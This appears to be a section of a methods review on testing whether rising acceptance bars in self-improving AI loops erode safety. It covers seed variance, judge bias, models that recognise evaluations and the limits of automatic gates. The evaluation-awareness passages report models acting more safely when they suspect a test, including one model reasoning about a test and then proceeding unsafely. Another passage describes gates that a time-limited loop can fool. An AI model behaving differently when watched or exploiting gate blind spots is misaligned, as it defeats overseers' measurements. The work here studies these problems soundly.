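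Differences can be larger than these. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes a small Llama model whose harm score after fine-tuning on the same data with the same settings could be 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the random seed. That was the study's most extreme case, and part of the difference came from randomness in the model's answers.

A small pilot gives only a rough idea of this variation. In one pilot, two of three identical training runs scored about 76 and the other scored 68.7. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) calculates from this spread that detecting a 6.3-point difference in accuracy would take about 11 runs per arm, and detecting a 3.2-point difference would take about 40. But with only three runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points, so the number of runs needed could be very different.

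Rare collapses are even harder to rule out. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that if something happens in none of eight runs, its true rate could still be as high as 37 per cent. The paper also pairs runs that share a seed and calculates how often randomly flipping the signs of their differences would produce a result at least as large. This test needs at least six pairs to reach the 5 per cent level, because all the differences point the same way by chance one time in 16 with five pairs and one time in 32 with six.

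The conclusion would apply mainly to the base model used. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) separates the variation in safety results due to the training data, the base model and the seed, and uses it to work out how many base models and seeds a study needs. Repeating the experiment on several small base models would probably be more informative than adding many more seeds for one. Small models also keep the cost down. Xu and colleagues spent $282 on the extra training seeds for one of their checks.

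### How the safety test can mislead

Tests that are too easy can hide a real difference. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) varied the strictness of a filter that blocks harmful prompts. On AdvBench, few harmful prompts got through across a wide range of settings. On the harder prompts in XSTest, many more got through as the filter became more lenient. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) also ran into this problem when comparing two ways of choosing safety examples. In one model, both reduced successful attacks almost to zero, which left little room for either to do better. A pilot should therefore find prompts that the starting model sometimes handles badly.

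A small test can show a difference that isn't real. Xu and colleagues first measured refusals with ten prompts and saw safety fall by 10 points. If the model answers each prompt once, a single changed answer can cause that drop. The drop disappeared with 50 prompts. Even then, three repeats gave changes of −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points, so the researchers concluded only that any real change was smaller than about 11 points.

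An AI judge's mistakes distort the comparison more if they differ between arms. Suppose 3 per cent of responses from both the fixed-bar and the rising-bar models are harmful. If the rising-bar models write longer and more polished answers, a judge might catch 90 per cent of the fixed-bar models' harmful responses but only 60 per cent of the rising-bar models'. The measured rates would be 2.7 and 1.8 per cent, so the rising bar would seem to improve safety. People who don't know which arm a response came from should check a sample from each, including responses that the judge called safe. A second AI judge helps catch random mistakes, but it may share the first one's bias.

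Reusing test items causes a similar problem, since a loop adapts to any questions that influence its decisions. Hamm and Zhang keep four separate sets: one available to the editing model, one for searching among drafts, one used only by the acceptance rule, and one for a single test at the end. The safety tests in this experiment belong in the final test set, and their results should not influence training in any arm.

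### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave more safely because it recognises that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell transcripts of safety and ability tests from transcripts of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where the score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, and guessing would score 0.5. The newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors, so recognition is likely to improve.

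These scores show what models can do when asked, but models may not consider whether they are being tested unless prompted. *SayDo* (2026) looked at unprompted suspicion of testing in models controlling simulated robots. On dangerous tasks with visible reasoning, models appeared to suspect a test in 19 per cent of single-turn cases and 6 per cent of longer ones. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the cases where it suspected a test and 39 per cent of the others. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, because the tasks that most resemble tests may also be the easiest to recognise as dangerous. In one case the model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be correct, then decided that it was probably expected to go ahead.

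Test recognition could bias a comparison of bars if models in some arms become better at it. Suppose every model gives harmful responses 4 per cent of the time in real use and 1 per cent of the time when it suspects a test. If fixed-bar models suspect 20 per cent of tests and rising-bar models suspect 80 per cent, the measured harm rates will be 3.4 and 1.6 per cent. The rising-bar models would look about twice as safe, although both groups give harmful responses equally often in real use. Such a change is realistic. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the share of tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being evaluated rose from 20 to 80 per cent over its training.

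Researchers should therefore measure recognition in every arm, using test cases drawn from real conversations where they can. These measurements can still be flawed. Li and colleagues found that 11 per cent of the variation in their scores for real conversations came from which model had written the replies. Questions that revealed recognition well in one model could work poorly in another. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims can mislead unless they state which kind of awareness was measured. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) recommends reporting how models describe the supposed test, because different descriptions go with different behaviour.

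Sometimes a model's awareness of being tested may be too large a problem to correct. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often said that it was being tested.

### What no automatic gate can guarantee

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic gate can accept all real improvements, and only those, for every possible agent. This limit would matter if the experiment showed that a rising bar causes harm, because developers might then look for such a gate.

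Their proof treats agents as computer programs and the gate as a program that always finishes with a decision. Suppose the current agent answers a question with 0 and the right answer is 1. Someone then proposes a new agent that runs a copy of the gate on the new agent's own code. The new agent answers 0 if the gate would accept it and 1 if the gate would reject it. The gate is wrong either way, because it accepts an agent that is no better or rejects one that is better. A standard theorem in computer science guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.

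Changing the gate doesn't avoid the problem. A gate that makes random choices also fails, even if it only has to be right two thirds of the time for each candidate. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the troublesome candidate harder to construct, but the candidate still exists. Looking for just one improvement among many proposals, instead of judging each of them, doesn't help either.

The result concerns the worst case and doesn't measure how often real gates make mistakes. Developers can still use a gate that accepts only changes that come with a proof of improvement. Such a gate never accepts a bad change, but it misses infinitely many good ones. Developers can also leave some decisions to people, since the theorem covers only automatic procedures. Or they can limit how long each candidate may run and how many candidates they consider. A gate can then check every candidate completely,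 and an agent that tries to run the gate inside itself runs out of time.

But a gate with a time limit is reliable only for what happens within that limit. Moser and colleagues show this with a simple loop. In a version with ten tasks, the first agent solves all ten, but too slowly for the test, so it scores 0. Each update makes the agent solve one of these tasks quickly and fail another. The test score rises by one every time, so the gate accepts each update, correctly by its own standard. After five updates the agent scores 5, but it can solve only five tasks instead of the original ten.

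Testing with a longer time limit would expose this loss at once. Moser and colleagues therefore suggest using a fixed limit for routine decisions and occasionally retesting with a longer one. In an experiment on rising bars, the final safety tests should likewise run longer than the gate's tests. It is still unknown how quickly hidden losses can grow if the system learns when the longer tests take place.
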